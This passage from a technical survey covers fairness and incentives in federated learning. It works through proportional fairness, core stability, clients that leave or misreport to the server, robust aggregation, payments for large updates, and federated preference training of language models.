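Σᵢ pᵢ(uᵢ − uᵢ*)/uᵢ* ≤ 0.

A model that meets this condition is proportionally fair, meaning that no other model gives a positive average relative gain. Proportional fairness is α-fairness with α = 1.

The converse holds even without convex losses. A proportionally fair model always maximises the sum of the logarithms of the utilities, because the logarithm of a utility never rises by more than the utility's relative gain. With equal weights, the model therefore maximises the Nash product and is the Nash bargaining solution for a fallback loss of M. John Nash derived that solution in 1950 from requirements that include Pareto optimality, equal treatment of parties in identical positions, and independence from the units of utility. Unequal weights drop the equal-treatment requirement and give larger clients more bargaining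 power.

Without convexity, a proportionally fair model may not exist. Suppose there are two clients and only two available models, one giving the clients utilities of 4 and 1 and the other giving them 1 and 4. Switching from either model to the other lowers one client's utility by 75 per cent and raises the other's by 300 per cent, an average gain of 112.5 per cent. So neither model is proportionally fair, although both maximise the Nash product.

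### The constant M as a fallback loss

In bargaining terms, M is the loss every client would suffer if the clients failed to agree. A client's effective weight is proportional to pᵢ/(M − fᵢ), so an improvement counts more the closer the client's loss is to M. The table shows the result in the emoji example with equal nominal weights.

| M | p | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
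| 1 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Unlimited | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.84 |

When M is very large, M − fᵢ is almost the same for every client, and PropFair approaches FedAvg. When M is barely above 0.693, the lowest loss B can have, almost any rise in B's loss would leave B with no gain, so p stays close to B's ideal. In this example, M therefore plays much the same role as q in q-FFL.

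Zhang and colleagues tried 2, 3, 4 and 5 for M and kept the value that performed best, which was 5 for CIFAR-10 and 2 for the other three datasets, including CIFAR-100. But a classifier that guesses evenly among the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 has a loss of 4.6, so at the start of training every client is far worse off than its supposed fallback of 2, and the logarithm is undefined.

They handle this by replacing the logarithm with a straight line whenever the loss on a batch is above M − 0.2, and by using smaller steps there. With M = 2, the rule multiplies the gradient by 1/(2 − f) if the loss f is below 1.8, and by 0.5 if it is above. The multiplier is therefore 0.67 for a loss of 0.5, 2 for a loss of 1.5, and only 0.5 for a loss of 2.5. As a result, the clients that the model serves worst can end up with less influence than those it serves well. It is unclear how often this happened in the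 experiments.

### PropFair's benchmark

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on three image datasets, divided unevenly by label, and on the Shakespeare data. They used 10 clients for each of the two CIFAR datasets and 20 for each of the others, and every client took part in every round. The table gives average accuracy followed by accuracy for the worst tenth of clients, in per cent, over three runs.

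| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 63.6 / 53.5 | 29.9 / 25.3 | 16.1 / 11.8 | 50.5 / 48.3 |
| AFL | 64.3 / 56.2 | 30.3 / 25.5 | 16.4 / 12.3 | 52.5 / 50.1 |
| q-FFL | 57.3 / 47.3 | 28.5 / 23.3 | 18.8 / 13.1 | 50.7 / 48.8 |
| TERM | 63.8 / 56.2 | 30.4 / 26.5 | 16.4 / 11.6 | 50.9 / 48.5 |
| FedMGDA+ | 61.9 / 52.8 | 23.7 / 19.0 | 13.9 / 9.7 | 44.2 / 42.7 |
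| PropFair | 64.8 / 58.1 | 31.8 / 28.9 | 18.0 / 13.5 | 52.3 / 49.8 |

PropFair did best for the worst tenth of clients on all three image datasets, but AFL did slightly better on Shakespeare. On TinyImageNet, PropFair's lead over q-FFL is smaller than the reported uncertainty. With ten clients, the worst tenth is a single client.

These differences probably come more from training than from the welfare rules. q-FFL used q = 0.1 throughout, which gives a client with twice the loss of another only 7 per cent more weight. Its objective was therefore almost the same as FedAvg's, yet it scored six points lower on CIFAR-10 and nearly three points higher on TinyImageNet. PropFair also beat FedAvg on average accuracy in every column, although changing only the balance between clients would normally lower the average.

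FedMGDA+ had the most equal results on Shakespeare, with a standard deviation of 0.99 points across clients. But every client had lower accuracy than under FedAvg, since FedMGDA+'s best-served client reached 46.3 per cent and FedAvg's worst-served client reached 48.2. Zhang and colleagues fixed FedMGDA+'s server step size at 1, unlike the original implementation, which may have hurt its performance.

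The PropFair paper also checked proportional fairness directly, using each client's test accuracy as its utility. On CIFAR-10, switching from PropFair's model to another method's changed accuracy by a relative average of −2.2 per cent for FedAvg, −1.3 for AFL, −13.0 for q-FFL and −1.8 for TERM. On CIFAR-100, continuing to train PropFair's model with each of the other methods gave average relative changes between −1.0 and +0.05 per cent, while continuing to train the other methods' models with PropFair gave gains of 9 to 14 per cent. Extra training alone can't explain the difference, because both comparisons included it. However, proportional fairness is defined over all possible models, and these tests compare only a few.

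### Coalitions and the core

A client that objects to a model may find others who agree with it. In cooperative game theory, an outcome is in the core if no group could do better by acting together. Ray Chaudhury, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability*, apply the idea to shared models. Again uᵢ is a constant M minus client i's loss. A group S of the n clients blocks a model θ if there is another model θ′ for which

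(|S|/n) uᵢ(θ′) ≥ uᵢ(θ) for every client i in S,

with a strict inequality for at least one of them. A model that no group can block is core-stable.

The factor |S|/n makes it harder for small groups to block. Half the clients can block only if some model would at least double the utility of every member, and a single client out of ten needs a tenfold gain. We can interpret the factor as a lottery in which the group chooses the model with probability |S|/n and otherwise gets nothing. A group can block with any possible model, including one it couldn't train on its own data, so we can't infer from core stability whether clients would leave.

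When S contains every client, the factor is 1, so a core-stable model is Pareto optimal. When S is a single client, that client must have at least 1/n of its highest possible utility. No rule can always guarantee every client more than this. For example, if a model divides one unit of utility among n clients, at least one of them gets 1/n or less, although each could have had the whole unit under some other model.

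CoreFed, the training method in the same paper, maximises the product of the clients' utilities. This is PropFair's objective with equal weights. When utilities are concave, which is the same as the losses being convex, the proportional fairness condition gives

Σᵢ uᵢ(θ′)/uᵢ(θ*) ≤ n

for the best model θ* and any other model θ′. Now suppose a group S could block θ*. Each member's ratio would be at least n/|S|, and at least one would be higher. Adding up the |S| ratios would give more than n, and the other clients' ratios can't be negative. This contradicts the inequality, so no group can block θ*.

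In the two-client emoji example, core stability may rule out very little. Suppose the model can only output probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and M is set to 3 because no single prediction can then have a loss above 3. B's highest possible utility is 2.31. Half of that corresponds to a loss of 1.85, but B's loss never exceeds 1.52, its value at p = 0.95. Every Pareto optimal model is therefore core-stable, and p = 0.73 is selected by maximizing the product of utilities. If M is instead set separately for each client, to that client's highest average loss (1.52 for B), core stability rules out every p above 0.875.

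### CoreFed's experiments

Ray Chaudhury and colleagues compared CoreFed with FedAvg on census data, handwritten digits and everyday images, each divided among three clients. The table gives the clients' utilities, so higher numbers are better.

| Dataset and model | FedAvg | CoreFed |
|---|---|---|
| Adult census data, logistic regression | 2.59, 0.77, 1.46 | 2.62, 0.90, 1.53 |
| MNIST digits, small neural network | 0.34, 0.29, 0.92 | 0.36, 0.41, 0.91 |
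| CIFAR-10, small neural network | 0.63, 1.40, 0.51 | 0.73, 1.35, 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network (VGG-11) | 0.25, 3.25, 3.46 | 1.63, 3.17, 3.32 |

The worst-off client gained in every row, and the others lost little or nothing. With the larger network, one client's utility rose more than sixfold while the other two lost 2 and 4 per cent. In a further test with ten clients, six gained and four lost.

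Ray Chaudhury and colleagues added up each client's ratio of FedAvg utility to CoreFed utility, and the total was below 3 in every three-client test. This shows that no group would block CoreFed's model in favour of FedAvg's, but a group might still prefer some other model.

The CoreFed results also provide little evidence that FedAvg's models were unstable. With three clients, a single client needs a threefold gain to block a model, and each client in a pair needs a 50 per cent gain. In the first three rows of the table, the largest gain from switching to CoreFed's model is 41 per cent. The only clear case is the larger network, where one client could have blocked FedAvg's model alone.

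### Noisy clients

Ray Chaudhury and colleagues argue that core stability protects clients with good data from a client with poor data. In their example, one model gives two clients low losses and a third, noisy client a very high loss. A second model reduces the noisy client's loss by a tenth but multiplies the other two clients' losses by ten. The second model scores better under both maximin and the plain average, but the researchers say it isn't core-stable because the first two clients would do much better without the third.

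Whether this is true depends on M. Suppose the losses are 0.01, 0.01 and 2.5 under the first model, and 0.1, 0.1 and 2.25 under the second. With M = 3, switching from the second model to the first cuts the first two clients' losses tenfold but raises their utilities only from 2.90 to 2.99, or 3 per cent. They would need a gain of 50 per cent to block the second model. The product of utilities is 4.5 for the first model and 6.3 for the second, so CoreFed would choose the second, which the example is meant to exclude.

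When researchers added noise to two of three clients' images, CoreFed raised the noisiest client's utility from 1.42 to 1.95 and slightly lowered the others'. This follows from its formula, which gives more weight to clients with higher losses. Like q-FFL and TERM, CoreFed doesn't distinguish a client the model serves badly from one with bad data.

### Who sets the fallback

Maximizing the Nash product favors a client with a good fallback. In the emoji example, different fallbacks produce very different models, even though the two clients have equal nominal weights.

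| Fallback | A's fallback loss | B's fallback loss | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| An older model with p = 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Each client's highest average loss, with p between 0.05 and 0.95 | 3.00 | 1.52 | 0.62 |
| The same constant for both | 2 | 2 | 0.71 |
| A good alternative for A only | 0.5 | 2 | 0.86 |

The older model suits B fairly well, so B has little reason to accept a higher p. In the bottom row, A can do quite well without an agreement and gets most of what it wants.

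Zhang and colleagues also describe the nadir point, an option from the literature on multi-objective optimisation. It sets each client's fallback to its loss under whichever client's ideal model suits it least. For A this is 0.693, its loss under B's ideal model. For B it is infinite, because A's ideal model is p = 1. As B's fallback loss grows, the bargaining solution moves towards p = 1, so the client that would suffer most without an agreement gets the worst terms.

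PropFair and CoreFed avoid arguments about each client's fallback by using a constant, M, set by whoever runs the training. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues require M to exceed the highest loss that any model could have on any example. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so meeting this requirement would make M infinite and turn CoreFed into FedAvg with equal weights. In practice, they set M to 3, 1 and 3 for the three datasets after looking at losses during training. These values don't fit all the results, since some utilities for the larger network are above 3, which is impossible with M = 3 unless a loss is negative.

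So these methods use the form of a bargain without its usual justification. A hospital might accept a negotiated result because the result reflects what the hospital could do alone. That reason doesn't apply when the result depends on a tuned constant instead, though the hospital might still like the model.

### Neural networks and the missing convexity

The proofs of proportional fairness and core stability require M − fᵢ to be concave. Linear and logistic regression meet this condition if M is large enough, but neural networks generally don't.

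PropFair's objective can be convex even when the clients' losses aren't. For example, the loss f(θ) = M − e^(−θ²) isn't convex, because it flattens out far from its minimum, but −ln(M − f(θ)) = θ² is convex. This works only because M exactly matches the level at which the loss flattens, so the property isn't much help with a real network.

Zhang and colleagues also prove, without assuming convexity, that PropFair approaches a neighbourhood of a stationary point. However, the proof assumes that the loss on every batch is at most M/2. With M = 2 that limit is 1, but an untrained classifier for 100 classes has a loss of more than 4. A stationary point also needn't be proportionally fair.

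For smooth neural networks, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues prove a local form of core stability. It only considers alternative models within a distance r of the current one, and a group can block only if its members gain k times as much as usual. If training has fully converged, their formula becomes

r = √(2(k − 1)n / (β Σᵢ 1/uᵢ)),

where β limits how quickly the gradients change. With three clients that each have a utility of 1, β = 100 and k = 1.1, the distance is 0.045. A group could still strongly prefer a model farther away, such as one it would reach by training from a different start. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues consider global guarantees unlikely for neural networks, because most fairness results in economics need convex preferences as well.

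### What a small group gets

Proportional rules are most useful to a minority that the majority would outvote under a weighted sum. The next table shows PropFair's results on the emoji example with M = 2 as B's share of the examples varies. Maximin gives p = 0.5 and a loss of 0.69 for B regardless of B's share.

| B's share | p under FedAvg | B's loss | p under PropFair | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
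| 50% | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 1.52 | 0.90 | 1.19 |
| 1% | 0.995 | 2.65 | 0.967 | 1.72 |

PropFair helps B most when B's share is small. At a 1 per cent share, it lowers B's loss by 0.93 and raises A's by only 0.03, though maximin would help B much more. B's protection comes mainly from the ceiling at M. With M = 10, most of that protection would disappear and B's loss would be 2.51.

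The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. In the weighted version of core stability, a group with a share w of the total weight can block a model only if another model would multiply every member's utility by at least 1/w. If the members all want the same thing, they are therefore guaranteed at least a fraction w of their highest possible utility. For a 10 per cent group with M = 2, that allows a loss of up to 1.87, whereas the group's loss under PropFair is 1.19. The guarantee shrinks with the group's share, so it is practically worthless for a single phone among a million.

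Zhang and colleagues present the small weight on small clients as an advantage over AFL, which handles small samples poorly. In their example, every client has the same true distribution, but two clients happened to draw opposite samples. No classifier can then bring the worst client's training error below 50 per cent, and AFL may return one that is wrong half the time on new data, although a classifier with an error of 10 per cent exists. PropFair largely ignores a client with an unrepresentative sample if it has few examples. It also gives little weight to a client with few examples and unusual needs, until that client's loss gets close to M.

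## Clients that leave or misreport

A hospital that dislikes the shared model can leave and use its own. A client that stays can send the server false information about its data, loss or update, which the server cannot check directly. Both choices depend on the aggregation rule, so a rule that seems fair when everyone cooperates can give a different result once clients respond to it.

### When a client does better alone

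Kate Donahue and Jon Kleinberg introduced a simple model of the decision to join in *Model-sharing Games* (2020). Each client j wants to estimate its own true mean from nⱼ noisy measurements. The noise has an average variance of μₑ, and the true means vary between clients with variance σ². A group pools its data by averaging its members' estimates with data-size weights, as in FedAvg. If the group has N measurements in total, client j's expected squared error is

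μₑ/N + σ² [Σᵢ nᵢ² + (Σᵢ nᵢ)²] / N²,

where both sums cover every member except j. The μₑ term is sampling noise, and the σ² term is the bias from pooling, which grows with the other members' share of the data. A client that trains alone has an error of μₑ/nⱼ.

If k clients each have n measurements, the formula becomes μₑ/(kn) + σ²(k − 1)/k. This is lower than μₑ/n exactly when n is below μₑ/σ², so the decision to pool depends on how much data each client has and not on how many clients there are. When n is large, the only core-stable arrangement is for everyone to train alone. (Core stability here means that no group of clients would all do better by leaving to train together, without the scaling factor in CoreFed's version.)

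Two clients of different sizes both gain from pooling if 2n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) is below μₑ/σ², and both lose if it is above. With three clients, their interests can diverge. *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2021) gives an example with μₑ = 10, σ² = 1 and clients with 1, 8 and 15 measurements. The table shows each client's expected error and the total, in which each error is weighted by the client's number of measurements.

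| Arrangement | Small client | Medium client | Large client | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alone | 10 | 1.250 | 0.667 | 30.0 |
| Medium and large together | 10 | 1.285 | 0.677 | 30.4 |
| Small and medium together | 2.691 | 1.136 | 0.667 | 21.8 |
| Small and large together | 2.383 | 1.250 | 0.633 | 21.9 |
| All together | 1.837 | 1.253 | 0.670 | 21.9 |

When all three pool, the small client's error falls by more than 80 per cent, but the other two do slightly worse than they would alone. The large client would be willing to pool with the small one, whose single measurement hardly affects the model. But the medium client's eight measurements shift the model away from the large client's mean, which adds more error for the large client than the reduction in noise removes.

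Grouping the small and medium clients gives the lowest total. But the small client would rather join the large one, which would accept it, so the only stable arrangement groups the small and large clients. Its total is less than half a per cent above the lowest.

This total weights clients by data size. If we weight every client equally or use maximin, pooling all three is best. But two clients would leave that pool because each loses about 0.003 in it, even though the small client gains more than 8.

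### How bad a stable arrangement can be

Donahue and Kleinberg call an arrangement individually stable if no client would rather train alone or move to another group whose members would all accept it. They prove that the worst individually stable arrangement has at most nine times the total error of the best possible arrangement.

The proof compares the highest error a client can have in a stable arrangement with the lowest it can have in any arrangement. In a stable arrangement, no client has an error above μₑ/nⱼ, because it would otherwise leave and train alone. A client with at least (μₑ + σ²)/(2σ²) measurements can never get below half that error, so its ratio is at most 2. A client with less data can never get below σ². If it has at least μₑ/(9σ²) measurements, its error when training alone is at most 9σ², so its ratio is at most 9. The smallest clients need a separate argument, because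 their errors when training alone can be very large. Donahue and Kleinberg show that in a stable arrangement these clients either belong to groups with enough data to keep their errors down or are all in one group.

Nine is an upper limit, and the ratio in the example is only 1.004. Making every client train alone, or making them all pool, can be arbitrarily worse than the best arrangement, so in this model letting clients choose their own groups is safer than imposing either of these. But the bound covers only the data-weighted total, so a small client could do very badly without affecting it much. The bound also assumes that each group can have its own model, so it doesn't apply if everyone has to use the same one.

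### What small clients get

Clients with less data generally have higher errors under data-size weighting. *Fairness in model-sharing games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2023) studies how large this difference can be. Its "egalitarian fairness" is a form of parity because it limits the ratio between any two members' errors. Donahue and Kleinberg prove a tight bound on this ratio that depends on the largest client's number of measurements and on μₑ/σ².

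Their other standard, proportional fairness, uses training alone as a baseline, where a client with 15 times as much data has one fifteenth of the error. They prove that if no member of a group would do better alone, the smaller client in any pair has at most k times the larger client's error, where k is the ratio of their data sizes. When the small and large clients in the example pool, the small client's error is 3.8 times the large client's, well below the limit of 15. When the medium and large clients pool, the ratio is 1.90, slightly above the limit of 1.875, and both would do better alone.

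The freedom to leave gives small clients some protection, although it doesn't make their errors equal. Donahue and Kleinberg don't recommend either standard for every case. The choice depends on whether a hospital lacked resources or made less effort, as in Carey and Wu's example of the hospital with poor scans.

### Clients that know they are unusual

Donahue and Kleinberg assume that clients know everyone's data sizes and the approximate values of μₑ and σ², but not how far their own means are from the others'. A client therefore can't tell whether it is an outlier, and its decision depends only on data sizes.

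*Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning* (Yi, Niu and Wei, 2025) makes the opposite simplification by assuming that all clients have n examples and that their known means are spaced Δ apart along a line. If k clients join, each has a loss of a/(kn) plus the distance from its mean to the group's average, where a is a constant that depends on the task. A client that trains alone has a loss of a/n.

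In equilibrium, where no client gains by changing its own decision, the clients that join are always neighbours on the line. With 25 clients, n = 100, a = 790 and Δ = 2, seven join. If every client had twice as much data, only three would. When Δ is below 0.63, all 25 join.

Any seven neighbours can form the group, so there are 19 possible groups, including one at each end of the line. If a group has already formed at one end, a client in the middle may not find it worthwhile to join. Nobody joining is also an equilibrium, because a client that joins an empty federation gets no extra data. A consortium may therefore need someone to organise the first group, even when all its members would benefit.

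### FedUCA: weights that keep clients in

The server can also try to keep clients by adjusting their weights. *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* presents one such method, FedUCA, for organisations such as hospitals. A client accepts the shared model only if it beats the client's own model on held-out data. Otherwise, the client continues with its own model and sends no update that round.

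1. Each client estimates how its accuracy would change with its weight r and fits the curve −ar² + br + c, with a above zero.
2. It sends the server a, b and c, along with the lowest utility it would accept.
3. The server considers several sets of weights, each with a randomly drawn probability. It chooses the sets so that every client's average utility reaches its minimum, if possible. If not, it minimises the sum of the squared shortfalls.
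4. The server merges the updates, giving each client its average weight across the sets. For clients that stayed out, it reuses their latest updates.

The fitted curves are concave, so a client's utility at its average weight is at least as high as its average utility across the sets. The server could use these average weights as a single set. Under these curves, mixing therefore can't satisfy any group of clients that a single set couldn't.

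On CIFAR-10, using five sets instead of one raised participation from 29 to 53 per cent and accuracy from 63.8 to 66.9 per cent. The single-set version also drops a constraint that gives every client the same total weight across the sets, which may explain part of the difference.

The next table gives accuracy and then participation, both in per cent, with the data divided unevenly among clients. All methods use the same test for accepting the shared model. The warm-start version of FedAvg makes every client take part in the first five rounds. IncFL is an earlier method that also tries to make participation worthwhile.

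| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 16.6 / 11.3 | 4.1 / 1.6 | 53.3 / 5.4 |
| IncFL | 32.4 / 10.3 | 4.2 / 1.5 | 37.1 / 35.1 |
| FedAvg, warm start | 47.7 / not given | 33.5 / not given | 77.6 / not given |
| FedUCA | 66.9 / 53.0 | 42.5 / 54.0 | 83.2 / 53.0 |

FedAvg does badly because the first average of very different models is poor. Most clients reject it, which leaves the server with fewer updates and makes the next model worse. Starting with five compulsory rounds prevents much of this, so a large part of FedUCA's lead over ordinary FedAvg comes from avoiding a bad start. On a less uneven split of CIFAR-100, FedUCA led warm-start FedAvg by only 1.2 points.

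Even with FedUCA, nearly half the clients stayed out. The method needs no payments, but it assumes that clients honestly report their curves and minimum utilities. A client that would accept 70 per cent accuracy might get more weight by claiming to need 75.

### What clients gain by exaggerating

The incentive to misreport depends on the rule, as a small example shows. The shared model is a single number x. Client A's ideal point is 0 and client B's is 1, with losses of ½x² and ½(1 − x)². Each has 100 examples, so if both are honest, all the rules in the table choose x = 0.5. Now suppose A stays honest while B misstates one quantity by a factor of three.

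| Rule | What B misreports | x | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of these | Nothing | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Data-size weights | Its number of examples | 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.031 |
| Equal weights | The size of its gradients | 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.031 |
| Nash product | Its loss without an agreement | 0.69 | 0.237 | 0.048 |
| Maximin | Its loss | 0.63 | 0.201 | 0.067 |
| q-FFL with q = 1 | Its loss | 0.59 | 0.174 | 0.084 |

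In the Nash row, each client's true fallback loss is 0.5, and B reports a third of that to make its fallback look better. In every other row, B overstates its loss.

Under q-FFL, the model settles where x/(1 − x) = 3^(q/(2q+1)). With q = 0, B gains nothing by overstating its loss, and as q grows, the result approaches the maximin one. So the more a rule favours badly served clients, the more a client can gain by pretending to be one. The gain is smaller than under data-size weights because B's true loss falls as the model moves towards it, which reduces B's weight. A rule based on loss gaps also gives clients a reason to understate the loss their own models could reach, since doing so widens their gaps.

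If both clients exaggerate, it is possible that neither gains. Suppose A has 300 examples and B has 100, so honest reports give x = 0.25. If the server accepts any claim up to 1,000, each client does better by claiming 1,000 whatever the other does. Both then claim 1,000, which gives x = 0.5, and the weights no longer reflect how much data each client has.

Chakarov and colleagues give an example in which one client hurts another by exaggerating its gradients. Four clients have the losses x², (x − 1)² + 1, 3(x − 2)² + 2 and (x − 0.5)² + 3. With honest gradients, the average loss is lowest at x = 1.25. If the client with the loss x² triples its gradients, the model moves to 0.94. That client's loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88, but the loss of the client whose optimum is x = 2 rises from 3.69 to 5.39. The average loss rises from 2.47 to 2.62.

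They also study a large group in which every client can scale its message. In the mean-estimation problem, clients on average exaggerate in equilibrium, which makes the shared estimate biased and noisier and raises every client's error. The conflict comes entirely from differences in their data, since none of them wants to harm the others.

### The median and the strength of preferences

When the model is a single number, using the median instead of the average removes the gain from exaggeration. Suppose a third client has an ideal point of 0.4. The median of 0, 0.4 and 1 is 0.4, and it is still 0.4 if B reports 3 instead of 1. B can change the median only by reporting a number below 0.4, which moves it further from B's ideal point.

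With only two clients, every number between 0 and 1 is a median. A common solution is to take the midpoint, but B could then report 2 and get 1. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) describes a remedy from the economist Hervé Moulin, which is to add a fictitious voter. If the server places this voter at 0.4, neither client can gain by misreporting. But the server has then chosen the result, because the voter's position becomes the median wherever it is placed between 0 and 1.

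The median also ignores the strength of clients' preferences. Suppose 51 clients want 0 and 49 want 1, and the 49 lose ten times as much as the others from the same deviation. The median is 0, but the total loss is lowest at x = 0.91. Clipping phone updates for privacy has a similar effect, because it limits how far a badly served minority can move the merged model. Any rule that responds to the strength of preferences needs evidence of it, and clients can exaggerate what they report.

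A real model has many parameters. One option is to take the median of each parameter separately. No single client can exploit this rule, although a group acting together sometimes can. The result may also not be a sensible compromise. For example, if three clients each want to give the whole budget to a different project, their votes are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median for each project is 0, so no project gets any money.

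The geometric median avoids this problem by choosing the point with the smallest total distance to the clients' vectors. Here, that point gives each project a third. In effect, every client pulls the result towards its own vector with the same force, however far away that vector is, so a dishonest minority can't move the result wherever it likes, as a single client can with an average.

But clients can still gain by misreporting. El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare a client's distance from the result when it is honest with its distance after its best misreport, and prove that no fixed limit on the ratio holds in every case. The worst cases occur when the other clients' vectors lie almost on a line. A client with an unusual target can then do better by reporting a vector closer to that line. If everyone does this, the reports cluster even closer to the line, and the vote may end up reflecting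 only the most divisive issue.

The gain from misreporting is limited if there are many other clients and their vectors come independently from a smooth distribution. With high probability, a client that reports honestly then ends up at most about 1 + α times as far from the median as it would with its best possible report. α depends on how sharply the average distance curves in different directions around the median. If it curves equally in all directions, α is zero. If the sharpest curve is four times the gentlest, α is between 0.25 and 3. The server can calculate the median without knowing the distribution, but it needs at least an estimate of the distribution to know how much a client could gain.

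These results apply to a single vote in which each client wants the outcome to be close to its target. Federated training aggregates models many times. Distance between model weights is also a poor measure of what a client wants, because networks with very different weights can make the same predictions.

### Capping reported sizes

Even a median offers little protection if clients choose their own weights. A weighted median equals the vector of any client with more than half the total weight, and a client can reach that share by claiming enough data. Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020), in *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, address this by capping the reported sizes. They assume that at most a fraction α of clients are dishonest. The server then sets the highest cap at which the fraction α of clients with the largest reported sizes holds no more than a share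 α* of the total weight.

Suppose nine of ten clients honestly report 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90 examples, while the tenth claims a million. If α is 10 per cent and α* is 40 per cent, the cap is 300. The tenth client's share of the weight falls from almost 100 per cent to 40 per cent (300 out of 750). The cap also applies if the client's claim is true, and the server then loses useful information about the precision of its data. A higher α protects against a larger number of dishonest clients but lowers the cap, which moves the weights closer to equality.

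Portnoy and colleagues tested the method with α = 10 per cent and α* = 50 per cent on the Shakespeare data and on MNIST digits. When all clients were honest, capped weights gave about the same accuracy as full data-size weights, while ignoring sizes gave lower accuracy, especially with an unweighted median. They then added either one attacker that claimed 10 million examples or enough attackers to make up a tenth of the clients, each claiming a million. Without a cap, accuracy quickly fell under all three ways of combining updates. With the cap, two of them remained accurate, the median and an average that drops extreme values.

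These attackers were trying to damage the model. Clients that want a better model for themselves are a harder case because they all have a reason to overstate their data, so far more than 10 per cent may lie. If the client with 10 examples also claims a million, the highest permitted cap rises from 300 to 880, and the two dishonest clients together hold 80 per cent of the weight. The method can limit the effect of a few false claims, but a client may still do better by lying.

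In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026) optimise the aggregation weights together with the model during training, for settings where some clients are malicious.

### Paying for large updates

Another approach is to make exaggeration expensive. Chakarov and colleagues have the server charge client i, in every round,

C(‖mᵢ‖² − the average of ‖mⱼ‖² over the other clients),

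where mᵢ is the update the client sends and C sets the size of the payments. Clients with unusually long updates pay, and those with short ones receive money. The payments always add up to zero, so the server makes no profit. In the two-client example, A and B have gradients of length 0.5 at x = 0.5, so neither pays. If B triples its gradient, it pays A 2C in that round.

They prove that, with a suitable C, a client can gain very little by exaggerating its gradients or adding noise to them if all the others are honest. The proof requires smooth, strongly convex losses, one gradient per client per round, and a reward that doesn't change too abruptly with the model. Clients must also be able to transfer money and value it against model quality. If the differences between clients stay within fixed limits, the most any client could pay falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of clients.

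They tested the payments with neural networks on handwriting, tweets and Shakespeare. They divided each dataset among three large clients, one of which scaled up its gradients. Without payments, this benefited the client clearly on the handwriting and Shakespeare data and slightly on the tweets. Large enough payments removed the benefit, which isn't surprising, since the experiment subtracted them from the client's utility. The more useful finding is that exaggeration helped the client in ordinary neural networks, outside the convex problems in the theory. The benefit was smaller when the server used a median.

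The theory allows clients to lengthen their updates but not shorten them. If B sends nothing at x = 0.5, it receives 0.25C from A, so a client that values money more than the model might hold back useful updates.

Honest clients with unusual needs also have to pay, because a model that serves them badly gives them long gradients. In the earlier emoji example with 90 users like A and 10 like B, training settles where each A user's gradient has length 0.05 and each B user's has length 0.45. In every further round, each B user would pay about 0.18C and each A user would receive about 0.02C, although everyone is honest and the model already suits the A users much better.

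## Federated preference training of language models

Clients can also influence a shared model by scoring its outputs, without training a copy of it. Mahmoud Srewa, Tianyu Zhao and Salma Elmalaki of the University of California, Irvine, developed this approach for language models in three papers, with countries and demographic groups as the clients. The server combines the clients' scores instead of model weights, so it still needs a rule for deciding whose scores count.

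### Learning from human preferences

Developers often adapt language models to people's wishes through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give every answer a score r, such that the probability of someone preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)).

The developers then train the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. A common algorithm for this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes high-scoring answers slightly more likely with each update.

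Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model, given enough data, learns the average of all groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the comparisons. Suppose 80 per cent of the comparisons come from people who prefer the more detailed answer 90 per cent of the time, and the rest come from people who prefer it 10 per cent of the time. The average probability is 0.74, so the reward model scores detailed answers about 1.05 higher, and the language model learns to write detailed answers for everyone.

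### PluralLLM

The earliest of the three papers, *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), trains a small model to predict how a group would answer survey questions. It uses the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys, which record the share of people who chose each option. In training, the predictor receives some questions with a group's actual answers and estimates the group's answers to other questions. Each group trains for six passes per round, and the server then combines the predictors by FedAvg, weighting each by the size of its group's data.

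The predictor receives some of a group's answers as input, so the same parameters can give different predictions for different groups. The equivalent in the emoji example would be to give the model some of a client's past choices before it picks p. It could then use p = 1 for A and p = 0.5 for B, the best value for each. A large enough predictor could serve every group well, so the size weights matter less here than in a model that has to give everyone the same output.

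On groups left out of training, the federated predictor scored about 4 per cent higher than a centrally trained one, with almost the same spread between groups. Srewa and colleagues also report that it converged 46 per cent faster, in 634 rounds compared with 1,180. But each federated round included six passes by every group, compared with one in each central round, so the federated predictor needed about three times as many passes. The extra training may also explain some of its higher score.

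### Combining scores instead of weights

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) used these predictors to train a language model. Each training round has four steps.

1. The server's language model answers a batch of survey questions by estimating what share of people would choose each option, or by ranking the options. The server sends the answers to every group.
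2. Each group uses its PluralLLM predictor, which no longer changes, to estimate its own members' opinions on the same questions.
3. The group scores each answer by how closely it matches those opinions and returns the scores.
4. The server combines the groups' scores into one reward for each answer and uses PPO to update the language model.

This avoids client drift in the language model, because only the server trains it and the groups always score its current version. It also keeps the survey data with the groups, although whoever runs the server could probably infer a group's predicted opinions from its scores on a few well-chosen answers.

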